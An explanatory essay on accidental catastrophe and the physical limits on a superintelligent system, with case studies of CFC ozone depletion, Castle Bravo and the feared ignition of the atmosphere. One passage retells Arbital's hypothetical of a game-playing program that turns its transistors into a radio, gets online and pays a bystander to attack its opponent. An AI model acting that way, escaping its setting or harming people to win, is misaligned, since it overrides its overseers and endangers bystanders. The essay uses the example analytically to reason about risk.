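# Catastrophe from limited knowledge and control, and the physical limits on superintelligent action

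## Background: intelligence, knowledge, control and physical limits

People who study the risks of powerful technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), deal with two easily confused questions. The first is how much harm a person, company or machine can do by accident while understanding little of its surroundings. The second is how much a system could do on purpose if it were as intelligent as anything can be. There is a long record of accidents in fields such as chemistry, weapons testing and nuclear power, but hardly any record of systems deliberately achieving far more than humans can. Arguments about the second question therefore draw on physics, games and simulations.

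Whether a system with little knowledge or control can cause a catastrophe is a separate question from what physics would allow a superintelligent system to do. A toddler with matches in a dry barn has no plan, knows nothing about combustion and can move a flame only a few centimetres, but may still burn the barn down. A structural engineer standing under a cracked beam may know to the hour when it will fail and still be unable to hold it up. Clumsy systems can therefore be dangerous even though physics limits what a perfect mind could do, and the disasters they sometimes cause do not show that a brilliant system could do anything it liked.

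### Knowledge, control, severity and amplifiers

Knowledge here means the true and relevant information that a system has or can get without running new experiments. A cook who is confident that the oil in the pan won't catch fire, when it is about to, lacks this knowledge. Control means the set of actions that a system can carry out on the world. A taxi passenger may know the roads better than the driver but have almost no control over the car.

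*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) makes a similar distinction between learning and control in proposing two measures of efficiency for physical agents. The first is the number of new bits of structure about the environment that an agent stores per joule it uses. The second is how much the agent's actions can influence what it later senses, also per joule. The definitions do not require an agent that scores high on learning to score high on control.

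Severity is how much harm an event does if it happens, regardless of how likely it is. A gas explosion that brings down a house is more severe than a small burn from a kitchen stove, even though such explosions are rare and small burns happen every day. The severity cap is the largest harm that an event of a given kind could do. For example, a campfire on a bare islet can burn at most the wood on the islet.

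An amplifier is a process that turns a small action into a large effect by using energy or material already present. The standard example is a match that sets fire to a barn. A burning match gives off about a thousand joules, while a tonne of dry wood holds more than fifteen billion, so the match supplies less than one part in ten million of the heat. The severity of an accident therefore depends much less on the strength of whoever starts it than on how much energy is stored in the surroundings and whether the small action can release it.

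### The limits on any system

Here, "superintelligence" means a system that far exceeds groups of humans at almost all mental tasks and still obeys physical law, though people also use the word for anything from a very good chess program to an all-powerful being. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses a similar standard. It describes a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. The report says this system would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and lists six kinds of limits that would still apply to it.

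Under fundamental physics, no signal can travel faster than light, and erasing information requires energy. Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound caps the information that a finite region with finite energy can contain. Some of these limits are so high that they hardly constrain anything. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer that turned all its mass into energy could perform about 10⁵¹ operations a second on 10³¹ bits.

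Time is a more ordinary obstacle. When nobody can simulate an experiment precisely enough, as with living organisms or whole economies, the only way to get the result is to run it and wait. Manipulating matter also takes time, energy and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of atoms are physically impossible to make with finite space and energy.

Any system has incomplete information and instruments of finite precision, which limits what it can predict and steer, most of all in chaotic systems, where small differences grow exponentially. More thinking does not remove these limits. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no computer can run. Its prediction method makes the fewest errors of any method, averaged over all the environments a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. It still makes errors, because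 it has to find out by observation which of those environments it is in. A real system can use feedback, measuring the result of an action and correcting the next one, as a person does when adjusting a shower.

The last two kinds of limits come from mathematics. Complexity theory identifies problems that, as far as anyone knows, no feasible computer could finish solving in the worst case, because the number of steps grows too fast with the size of the input. Logical limits hold even with unlimited time. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

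Genewein and colleagues caution that the limits on a superintelligence do not easily allow predictions about particular feats, such as curing ageing, simulating a full human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. They use chess to explain why. A superintelligence will not play provably perfect chess, because that would require searching a tree of possible games too vast for any machine. This hardly matters, since programs play superbly by using rules of thumb and searching a tiny fraction of the tree. A useful negative result would have to show both that a problem is hard and that it has no good approximate solution, and theorists know much less about the second. For many problems, the only way to learn how good a shortcut is may be to find it and run it.

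The same caveat applies to anyone who is sure that a superintelligence *would* cure ageing, because the list doesn't support that claim either. The chess argument applies to complexity but not to physics. Rules of thumb can play almost perfect chess, but physical bounds such as the speed of light are exact, and no rule of thumb gets around them. These bounds are often very far from anything people are doing, and the resources used in computation show how far.

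### The energy cost of computing and the speed of signals

Computers throw information away constantly. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives a simple case: an AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and nothing in the output tells which. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that losing information in this way has a minimum price in heat. For one bit the price is

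E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2, about 0.693, reflects the two states that a bit can have. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Experimenters confirmed the limit in 2012, as *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) notes.

One gigawatt is a billion joules a second. Dividing by the price of a bit gives about 3.5 × 10²⁹ erasures a second.

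AI data centers are reaching about a gigawatt of power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the Amazon site at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, could draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware in November 2026. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee ranked next, at about 946 megawatts. Colossus 2 has the largest computing capacity of any data center in the world, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI projected that it would reach the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in July 2026. One H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the site could perform up to about 1.1 × 10²¹.

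Comparing that with Landauer's limit requires knowing how many bits an operation erases. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the loss at between N and N log N bits for N-bit numbers, or 16 to 64 bits here. At full speed, Colossus 2 would then erase roughly 2 × 10²² to 7 × 10²² bits a second. Landauer's limit would permit about 3.3 × 10²⁹ bits a second on the same power, roughly 5 million to 20 million times as many.

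Most of the gap comes from how engineers build chips. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) analyzed the energy use of the standard technology, in which transistors lose nearly all the energy of their stored charge as heat every time they switch. They put a 16-bit operation at about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), sending a single bit across the chip at about 600, and fetching one from main memory at about 5,000. A reliable switch also needs ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum energy. Their central estimate was that this technology could become about 200 times more efficient before it stops improving, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction. Its efficiency would then still be tens of thousands of times below Landauer's limit.

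Reversible computing may also offer a way around the limit, which applies to erasing information. A reversible computation erases nothing, because its inputs can always be worked out from its outputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* reports no known fundamental minimum energy for such computing, although practical reversible machines would need very different circuits. Takahashi and Hayashi caution that a computer can seem to beat the limit if it keeps drawing on blank memory and nobody counts the energy used to blank it.

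Landauer's limit on the minimum energy of computation is real but nearly irrelevant here. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so physics permits human-level thought at that power, and a gigawatt would run fifty million brains. The minimum energy needed for thinking is therefore unlikely to be what stops a very intelligent system from doing a particular thing.

The speed of light is a tighter constraint. Light travels 300,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs about 67 milliseconds to cover the roughly 20,000 kilometres along the surface to the far side of the Earth, and about half as long again in optical fibre. An H100 chip runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second, and Ho and colleagues point out that light travels only 16 centimetres in one cycle. The chip completes more than 120 million cycles in the time a signal takes to reach the far side of the Earth. A system with parts on several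 continents therefore cannot react as a single unit at the speed of its own chips, because each part has to act on outdated information about the others. How much such a limit matters depends on the task. The delay is no great handicap against human opponents, since a person takes longer than 67 milliseconds to react to anything.

### Unseen and nonexistent capabilities

Tic-tac-toe is simple enough for anyone to know completely. Players can fill its nine squares in at most 362,880 different orders, and a patient person could check every line of play and find that a player who makes no mistakes never loses. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, points out that even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. A superintelligence would therefore never beat such a person, no matter how many games they played.

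But a real game takes place in a room, with a referee who might take a bribe, an opponent who might get distracted, and, if one player is a computer, a power supply and wiring. Arbital describes a hypothetical program that turns its transistors into a makeshift radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player in the face. The example is deliberately absurd, but an analyst who had checked all 362,880 move orders would have missed both this strategy and the possibility of bribing the referee.

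The example contains two different errors. The first is to fear that a clever enough machine will discover an opening that beats sound play on the board. No such opening exists, so this is a nonexistent capability, something that a person or model wrongly treats as possible. The second is to overlook the bribe, which is an unseen capability, something that is possible but that the people judging the risk have not thought of. Nonexistent capabilities usually come from model error, a difference between how a person or program represents the world and how the world works. Model error can just as easily lead people to miss a real option.

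People who lack the relevant knowledge have difficulty telling an unfamiliar device that works from one that is physically impossible. Arbital's example is an eleventh-century household that wants to cool its rooms. Its members would understand a plan to run river water over the walls. If they saw a sketch of an air conditioner with no explanation, they would have no reason to think it would work, because they don't know the relevant facts about gases and pressure. One could add that a sketch of a perpetual-motion wheel, which is impossible, would have looked no stranger to them and perhaps more sensible.

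Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, calls a domain rich, relative to our own intelligence, when it meets two conditions. The first is that its possible strategies are too numerous and irregular for us to find all the best ones by searching. The second is that our knowledge of its rules does not let us easily establish that some event is impossible or some goal is out of reach. Tic-tac-toe meets both conditions when it is played in a room, though the game on paper meets neither. Yudkowsky claims that almost all real-world problems are in rich domains, or may be for all we know, because most real things interact with many other real things.

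Because "almost all" is vague, he also proposes a working version. It uses as a baseline a machine that can only output whether a given statement has a proof in standard set theory. If a superintelligence has more complicated options than that machine, we should assign at least a one-in-three probability that it has strategies we cannot foresee. He stipulates the one-third to make the claim usable. It is not the probability that any of these strategies leads to a particular disaster.

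Being unable to rule out a route to catastrophe is not in itself evidence that one exists, though arguments about superintelligence often treat it as evidence. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Let R be the hypothesis that there is a hidden route to some catastrophe, and F the observation that people have failed to rule one out. In a rich domain, people will nearly always fail whether or not a route exists, so P(F | R) and P(F | not R) are both close to one, and by Bayes' rule the odds on R barely change. The more right Yudkowsky is that nearly every real setting is rich, the weaker the inference from F to R becomes, because people will then fail to rule out a route in nearly every setting. A failed search for a proof of impossibility is evidence for R only where such a proof, if it existed, would have been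 easy to find.

Yudkowsky himself mostly uses the idea as a rule of caution. He argues that designers should assume that something smarter than they are will look for the smallest loophole in their safety reasoning, and should treat even an apparently narrow setting conservatively. This is defensible as engineering, where a wrong guess may have very serious consequences, but it does not provide an estimate of how probable or severe any given catastrophe is. Such an estimate requires a mechanism, a record of comparable surprises, or a bound that holds whatever the mechanism is.

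Bounds of this last kind exist in rich domains. Nobody can list every way of winning at tic-tac-toe in a real room, but all of them conserve energy and none involves sending a message faster than light. Similarly, someone who knows little about how the campfire on the islet might spread can still put an upper limit on the damage by counting the trees.

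## Ozone depletion: global harm from a chemical thought to be safe

In the late 1920s home refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, which are all poisonous, and leaks sometimes killed people. General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked the engineer Thomas Midgley to find a safer fluid. In 1928 Midgley and the chemist Albert Henne settled on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Over the next sixty years these gases thinned the ozone layer over most of the planet, though nobody who made, sold or bought them intended it.

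Midgley's team checked for problems that could arise in a kitchen. The gas had to boil at a convenient temperature, not burn, and be safe for animals to breathe. The first toxicity test used a single guinea pig, which lived. Midgley later recalled that he had bought five bottles of one ingredient, four of which contained an impure salt that would have produced phosgene, a poison gas. He happened to open the good bottle, and believed he would have dropped the idea if the guinea pig had died. At a chemistry meeting in April 1930, he inhaled a lungful of the new gas and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither toxic nor flammable.

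Nobody checked where the gas went after it leaked, and in 1930 that would have been very hard. Sydney Chapman published the first theory of how sunlight makes ozone that year, and no instrument could detect traces of CFCs in outdoor air until James Lovelock built one in 1957. By the early 1970s this ignorance was harder to excuse. Lovelock sailed from Britain to Antarctica and found CFC-11, a common spray-can propellant, in the air all along the route. In 1973 he wrote that it presented "no conceivable hazard".

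### From the kitchen to the stratosphere

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, between about 15 and 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units, and 100 units correspond to a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. A typical value is about 300 units, or three millimetres.

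Most gases that people release never reach the ozone layer. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Sherwood Rowland listed three processes that remove them from the lower atmosphere. Sunlight breaks up coloured gases such as chlorine, rain washes out soluble gases such as hydrogen chloride, and oxidation destroys almost every compound with a carbon-hydrogen bond. None of these processes removes CFCs, which are colourless, barely dissolve in water and have no carbon-hydrogen bonds. The stability that made CFCs safe to breathe therefore also allowed them to reach the ozone layer. Methyl chloride, one of the poisons they replaced, has carbon-hydrogen bonds and mostly breaks down within about a year.

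Winds mix CFCs through the lower atmosphere in a year or two, even though the molecules are heavier than air, and rising air in the tropics slowly carries a little of the mixture into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light is strong enough to split CFC molecules only above roughly 20 kilometres. Because so little of the atmosphere is that high at any time, an average molecule of CFC-11 lasts about 50 years, and one of CFC-12, the usual refrigerant, about 100.

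When the ultraviolet light finally strikes, it knocks a chlorine atom (Cl) loose. The atom then takes part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone through a cycle of two reactions. In the first, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. In the second, a free oxygen atom combines with the one the chlorine took, forming ordinary oxygen and releasing the chlorine to react again. Chlorine is therefore a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being consumed. The cycle pauses whenever the chlorine is bound in a harmless compound, and ends when the chlorine sinks into the lower atmosphere and rain removes it.

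Textbooks usually say that one chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules. A rough calculation supports this for the upper stratosphere. Near 40 kilometres, where free oxygen atoms are common, an active chlorine atom completes the cycle in about half a minute of daylight. If it is active a fifth of the time, it destroys almost 300 ozone molecules a day and reaches 100,000 in about a year. This total doesn't subtract the new ozone that sunlight keeps making, so chlorine lowers the level at which ozone settles but doesn't remove it all.

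Chlorine supplies almost none of the energy released when ozone breaks down. Ozone already holds more energy than ordinary oxygen because it absorbed energy from sunlight when it formed. Chlorine only makes that energy easier to release, as the match does with the barn. A household refrigerator held over 100 grams of CFC-12. If each chlorine atom destroys 100,000 ozone molecules, 100 grams could destroy about eight tonnes of ozone.

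Persistence multiplies the effect again. If factories release an amount E of a gas each year and its average lifetime is τ years, the quantity in the air climbs towards

B = E × τ.

If a million tonnes of a gas are emitted each year, the atmosphere holds at most about a million tonnes if the gas lasts one year, but the total climbs towards 100 million if it lasts 100 years. According to Physics Today, the world produced about a million tons of CFCs a year from 1974 to 1990. Without that mass market, CFCs would have done little damage, even with their long lifetime and catalytic effect on ozone.

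### A prediction that was right about the cause and wrong about the place

Rowland heard of Lovelock's measurements in 1972 and wondered what would become of the gas. He gave the problem to Mario Molina, who had just joined his laboratory. They found no process in the lower atmosphere that would destroy CFCs, worked out the chlorine cycle, and published the argument in *Nature* in June 1974. A few months later they estimated that releasing a million tons a year would eventually remove 7 to 13% of the world's ozone.

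The Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen saw a draft of their paper in 1974 and immediately built a model of what continued CFC use would do, as ESA's *Paul J. Crutzen* recounts. He calculated ozone losses of up to 40% near an altitude of 40 kilometres. By 1976 the evidence was strong enough for the United States to announce a ban on CFCs in spray cans, which took effect after 1978. Other uses grew, so total production stayed level. Chemists kept revising the reaction rates, and the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual global loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2 and 4% in 1984, which made the problem appear to be shrinking.

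In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that average October ozone over Halley Bay had fallen by 1984 to little more than half its level in the early 1970s. Their figures came from ground measurements at the station, where the survey had kept records since the 1950s. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its data-processing software flagged readings under 180 Dobson units as suspect because nobody had expected ozone to go that low. Scientists now define the "hole" as the area with less than 220 units (Kovac, 2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing, but extreme weather*). Crutzen (1997) ranked the discovery among the greatest surprises in the history of the atmospheric sciences.

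The models had not predicted the Antarctic ozone loss because they included only reactions between gases. Most of the chlorine in the lower stratosphere is in two compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not destroy ozone. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air so cold, below about −78 °C, that thin clouds form in the stratosphere. The two compounds react with each other on the surface of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas, which builds up in the dark. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms.

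Free oxygen atoms are scarce at this height, so the ordinary cycle would run slowly. But two ClO molecules can join, and sunlight then frees both chlorine atoms without needing free oxygen. The rate of this step rises with the square of the ClO concentration, so doubling the ClO quadruples the rate. This helps explain why a deep hole opened within about ten years, although CFCs had been building up for several decades. In 1987, James Anderson's instruments on a research aircraft flying into the vortex recorded ClO rising sharply just where ozone fell.

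The air in the vortex contains about three parts per million of ozone and three parts per billion of chlorine. Each chlorine atom therefore has to destroy about a thousand ozone molecules in a single spring to remove nearly all the ozone. This is far fewer than 100,000, but the depletion is noticeable because sunlight replaces little of the lost ozone before the vortex breaks up.

Molina and Rowland identified the right chemicals and catalyst, and their estimate of the eventual global ozone loss was reasonable, but they left out an important reaction. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test made the same kind of error. In both cases, more precise values for the reactions already in the model would not have revealed the missing one.

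### The world without a treaty

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts ozone-depleting chemicals, in September 1987. To find out what it prevented, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated in 2009 a "world avoided", in which governments never regulated these chemicals and production grew by 3% a year. Their model included the effects of chemistry, sunlight and winds on one another. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Around 2040 the global average fell below 220 Dobson units, the level that defines the Antarctic ozone hole today. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone held steady until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years, because the air had become cold enough for the same surface reactions that destroy ozone over Antarctica. By 2060 the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than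 doubled in northern mid-latitude summers.

In 2021, Paul Young and colleagues modelled what would have happened to plants if CFCs had kept increasing by 3% a year. They simulated the ozone layer to calculate the extra ultraviolet light, then used the result in a vegetation model in which that light slows growth. In their model, plants and soils held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century, which would have added 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air and caused 0.5 to 1 °C of warming. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, and the team estimated the combined extra warming at about 2.5 °C.

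These numbers depend heavily on the assumed 3% annual growth in production. At that rate production doubles about every 23 years, but actual production had been flat since 1974, before any treaty, partly because of the American ban. The simulations also assume that nobody reacts for decades, even as people burn in the sun much faster than their parents did. Young's team also had to consider ultraviolet levels beyond those tested in experiments on plants. The two studies are best read as estimates of how severe this mechanism could become if only chemistry limited it, not as predictions of what people would have allowed. Even flat production, however, would have kept raising the amount of chlorine in the air for many decades, because the gas lasts so long.

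The treaty's parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen by about a third relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. The official 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

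Weather affects the ozone hole, so a single year is a poor measure of progress. In 2025 the greatest shortfall of ozone in the hole was 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. It averaged 9.6 million square miles, a size NOAA (2026) attributed to an unusually strong polar vortex. Newman estimated that it could have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

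The treaty exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators made the untested assumption that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. But according to an April 2026 study in *Nature Communications*, described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), this use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% of the chemicals escape. At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years.

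### What kept the harm down, and how much of it was luck

Factories' limited capacity to make CFCs helped contain the damage, as did the fact that chlorine destroys the most ozone only in extreme cold. The slowness of the process mattered more, because it left time to detect the harm and respond. Eleven years passed between the chemists' prediction and the discovery of ozone loss at Halley Bay, and by then diplomats were already negotiating. The first version of the treaty only halved CFC production, but within five years governments tightened it to a full phase-out as the evidence came in and manufacturers found substitutes.

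The ozone layer also recovers slowly because CFCs persist in the air. Closing every CFC factory in 1985 would not have removed the gas already there. A correction that takes effect over half a century works only if the damage in the meantime is bearable, as it was in this case.

In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, Crutzen (1995) attributed this largely to good fortune, concluding that "mankind has been extremely lucky". He argued that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. Atom for atom, bromine destroys ozone about 60 times as effectively as chlorine, because sunlight easily breaks up the compounds that would otherwise hold it inactive, so it doesn't need polar clouds to activate it. Crutzen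 pointed out that nobody had thought about the atmospheric effects of either element before 1974.

The alternative was plausible, because companies did make such compounds, the halons, mostly for fire extinguishers. One of them, halon 1301, also served as a refrigerant at very low temperatures. The Montreal Protocol lists it as ten times as destructive to ozone per kilogram as CFC-11.

Crutzen's scenario is possible, but it was probably less likely than what actually happened. Seawater contains nearly 300 times as much chlorine as bromine by weight, and the price difference would have discouraged manufacturers from putting bromine into millions of spray cans. Many bromine compounds also break down sooner than CFCs, so less of the gas would have reached the stratosphere. Crutzen is clearly right, though, that concern for ozone had no part in the choice. Cost and convenience only happened to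 favour the less dangerous element.

The timing was fortunate too. Lovelock had built his detector for other purposes. By 1971, Crutzen and the American chemist Harold Johnston had worked out how nitrogen oxides destroy ozone, and a dispute over supersonic airliners had drawn attention to the subject. If CFCs had become a mass product thirty years earlier, the hole might have opened before anyone could explain it.

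### One actor or a whole industry

A sceptic could object, largely correctly, that this was an industry failing over half a century, and that we can learn little from it about a single company or machine that acts quickly. Producing a million tonnes of CFCs a year takes mines, chemical plants and hundreds of millions of customers, and no single system acquires those in a week. We also can't infer from this case how often such harms occur. Industry mass-produces thousands of chemicals, and people remember CFCs because they caused harm. Estimating worst cases from a short record is hard anyway, as the Fukushima tsunami showed.

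Yet the industry's size affected only how much of the chemical was produced. Causing the harm required no understanding of the stratosphere. A handful of people chose the molecule in a few days, and it sold widely because the product was good. One actor with a useful product and no knowledge of its side effects could start the same process.

Acting faster would have removed the chance to correct the mistake. Suppose someone had released all the CFCs of 1974 to 1990, about 17 million tons, in one week of 1974. All 17 million tons would still have had to be manufactured, the gas would still have needed years to rise, and each chlorine atom would have destroyed no more ozone than it actually did. But Molina and Rowland's warning would have been useless, because there would have been no production left to stop.

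## Castle Bravo and the ignition of the atmosphere: a real reaction missed and an impossible one feared

A nuclear bomb releases nearly all its energy in about a millionth of a second, too fast for anyone to correct a mistake, so its designers have to work out beforehand which nuclear reactions will matter. American weapons physicists misjudged one of these reactions, and the Castle Bravo test in 1954 released two and a half times as much energy as they expected. In 1942, physicists in the same programme had feared that a bomb might start a nuclear reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Nobody could have told from plausibility alone that the reaction misjudged in 1954 was real and the one feared in 1942 was impossible.

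### A reaction missing from the calculation

The United States exploded Castle Bravo on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific territory it then administered for the United Nations. The device was thermonuclear, meaning it used fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the test's planners expected a yield of 6 megatons (one megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). It yielded 15 megatons, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, and remains the largest American nuclear explosion.

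Published accounts attribute the difference to the lithium in the fuel, which contained both stable isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7, whose nuclei differ by one neutron. The designers assumed that lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing, but it also reacted in the explosion and added a great deal of energy. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, class this as a failure of the model and not of the theory. The designers understood nuclear reactions well enough, but their model of this explosion left one out, much as the ozone models left out reactions on the surface of cloud particles. The reason they underrated lithium-7 is less clear because, according to the National Security Archive, the details of the miscalculation are still classified.

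The designers missed the lithium reaction, but the high yield did not surprise everyone. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, cite a radiotelegram of 18 February 1954 in which the designers gave an upper limit for the yield that was as large as the actual yield. They had calculated this limit at the request of the scientists running the test. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already ordered aircraft to keep a distance suited to a yield above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have saved lives.

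Such an upper limit is possible because a bomb can't release more energy than its fuel holds, whichever reactions take place. The actual yield was 2.5 times the designers' best guess but close to their worst-case estimate.

### Fallout on the Marshall Islands and the Lucky Dragon

Radioactive debris began falling on inhabited atolls within hours. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 islanders received too much radiation. The people of Rongelap, about 110 miles from the test site, suffered severely, and American forces did not evacuate them until two days after the explosion. In all, the United States moved 236 islanders and 28 of its own servicemen, and some islands stayed uninhabitable for years. The US National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from American tests might account for as much as 1.6% of all cancers among Marshallese alive between 1948 and 1970. The National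 Security Archive reports that the estimate was 55% for the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae.

Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached the atolls even if lithium-7 had not raised the yield above the forecast. A 7-megaton test later in the same series produced a cloud of similar size, which spread 45 miles across in ten minutes. They attribute the contamination to another gap in the forecasters' model, which made too little allowance for fallout from the stratosphere. In 1952, monitors had found puzzlingly little debris from a 10-megaton test called Mike, and Bravo's planners took this as a sign that they could leave people on the nearby atolls. But Bravo was detonated on a reef, which filled its cloud with coral grains heavy enough to fall the same day.

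Before the test, Navy scientists had also scaled up the fallout from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada. Scientists later repeated the scaling with Bravo's true yield, nearly 14,000 times that of the Nevada explosion, and the map still showed the inhabited atolls far outside the dangerous area. Correcting the lithium error alone would therefore not have protected anyone on Rongelap. The weather was not to blame either. The wind at the heights that mattered differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error, although Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that it had failed to follow the forecast.

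The Japanese tuna boat Lucky Dragon No. 5 was about 85 miles east of the explosion. It was outside the zone that the United States had closed to shipping, by 25 miles according to Kunkle and Ristvet and by 14 according to the National Security Archive. Its distance from the zone had little bearing on the crew's safety, because the zone was meant to keep foreign observers away, not to show where fallout might land. Ash fell on all 23 men, and they developed radiation sickness. The world learned of the accident after they reached port on 14 March.

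The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. American doctors blamed an infection and what they considered reckless overtreatment, including dozens of transfusions. Others attribute his death to radiation sickness. Bravo led to his death on either account, because he would not have needed the transfusions without the fallout. In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million for losses from this and other tests.

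### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The energy of Castle Bravo came from fuel inside the device, which capped the yield. The wartime fear was that a bomb could start a reaction fuelled by the whole atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and when two nitrogen nuclei fuse into magnesium and helium they release up to 17.7 million electronvolts, or about 3 × 10⁻¹² joules. Fusing all the nitrogen in the atmosphere this way would release more than 2 × 10³² joules, as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in about 40 million years. Since this energy would come from the air, the small size of a bomb was not enough reason to dismiss the danger.

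Edward Teller, who later promoted the hydrogen bomb, raised the possibility of igniting the atmosphere at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942 (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct Los Alamos, took it seriously enough to take a train to the Midwest to discuss it with the physicist Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, later head of the Los Alamos theorists, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation and thought ignition extremely unlikely.

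Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, casts doubt on the popular story that Compton would let the work continue only if the chance of burning the atmosphere was below three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. Bethe, who considered ignition "simply impossible", later denied that anyone had calculated such a probability.

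Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case against ignition in 1946, in a classified report for the Los Alamos National Laboratory. They imagined an explosion that heats some air so much that its nitrogen nuclei begin to fuse. The fragments fly off at high speed and share their energy with the nuclei around them, which keeps the air hot. But the nuclei also pass energy to the electrons, and fast electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air at these temperatures is transparent to the X-rays, so their energy escapes. The reaction can spread only if, in each region it enters,

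energy released by fusion per second > energy lost by radiation per second.

Damp wood goes out for a similar reason, because it loses heat faster than burning supplies it. The three physicists compared the two rates over a wide range of temperatures and found that the losses were always greater. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor, and found it disquieting that it shrank as the temperature rose.

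Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the authors deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that two nuclei fuse every time they meet, as if there were no electrical repulsion between them. They also assumed that every fusion yields the full 17.7 million electronvolts and that this energy heats the air on the spot.

Even then, a bomb would have to heat a large sphere of air to an extreme temperature. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimated the dangerous temperature at roughly 100 billion degrees and the sphere's minimum radius at 57 metres, because in a smaller one the fragments would fly out before they had given up their energy. By a rough calculation, heating just the nuclei in that sphere, about 4 × 10³¹ of them, would take about 10²⁰ joules, some 1,600 times the yield of Castle Bravo. In a larger fireball,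 X-rays would also carry off more energy, because they would collide with hot electrons on their way out and gain energy from them.

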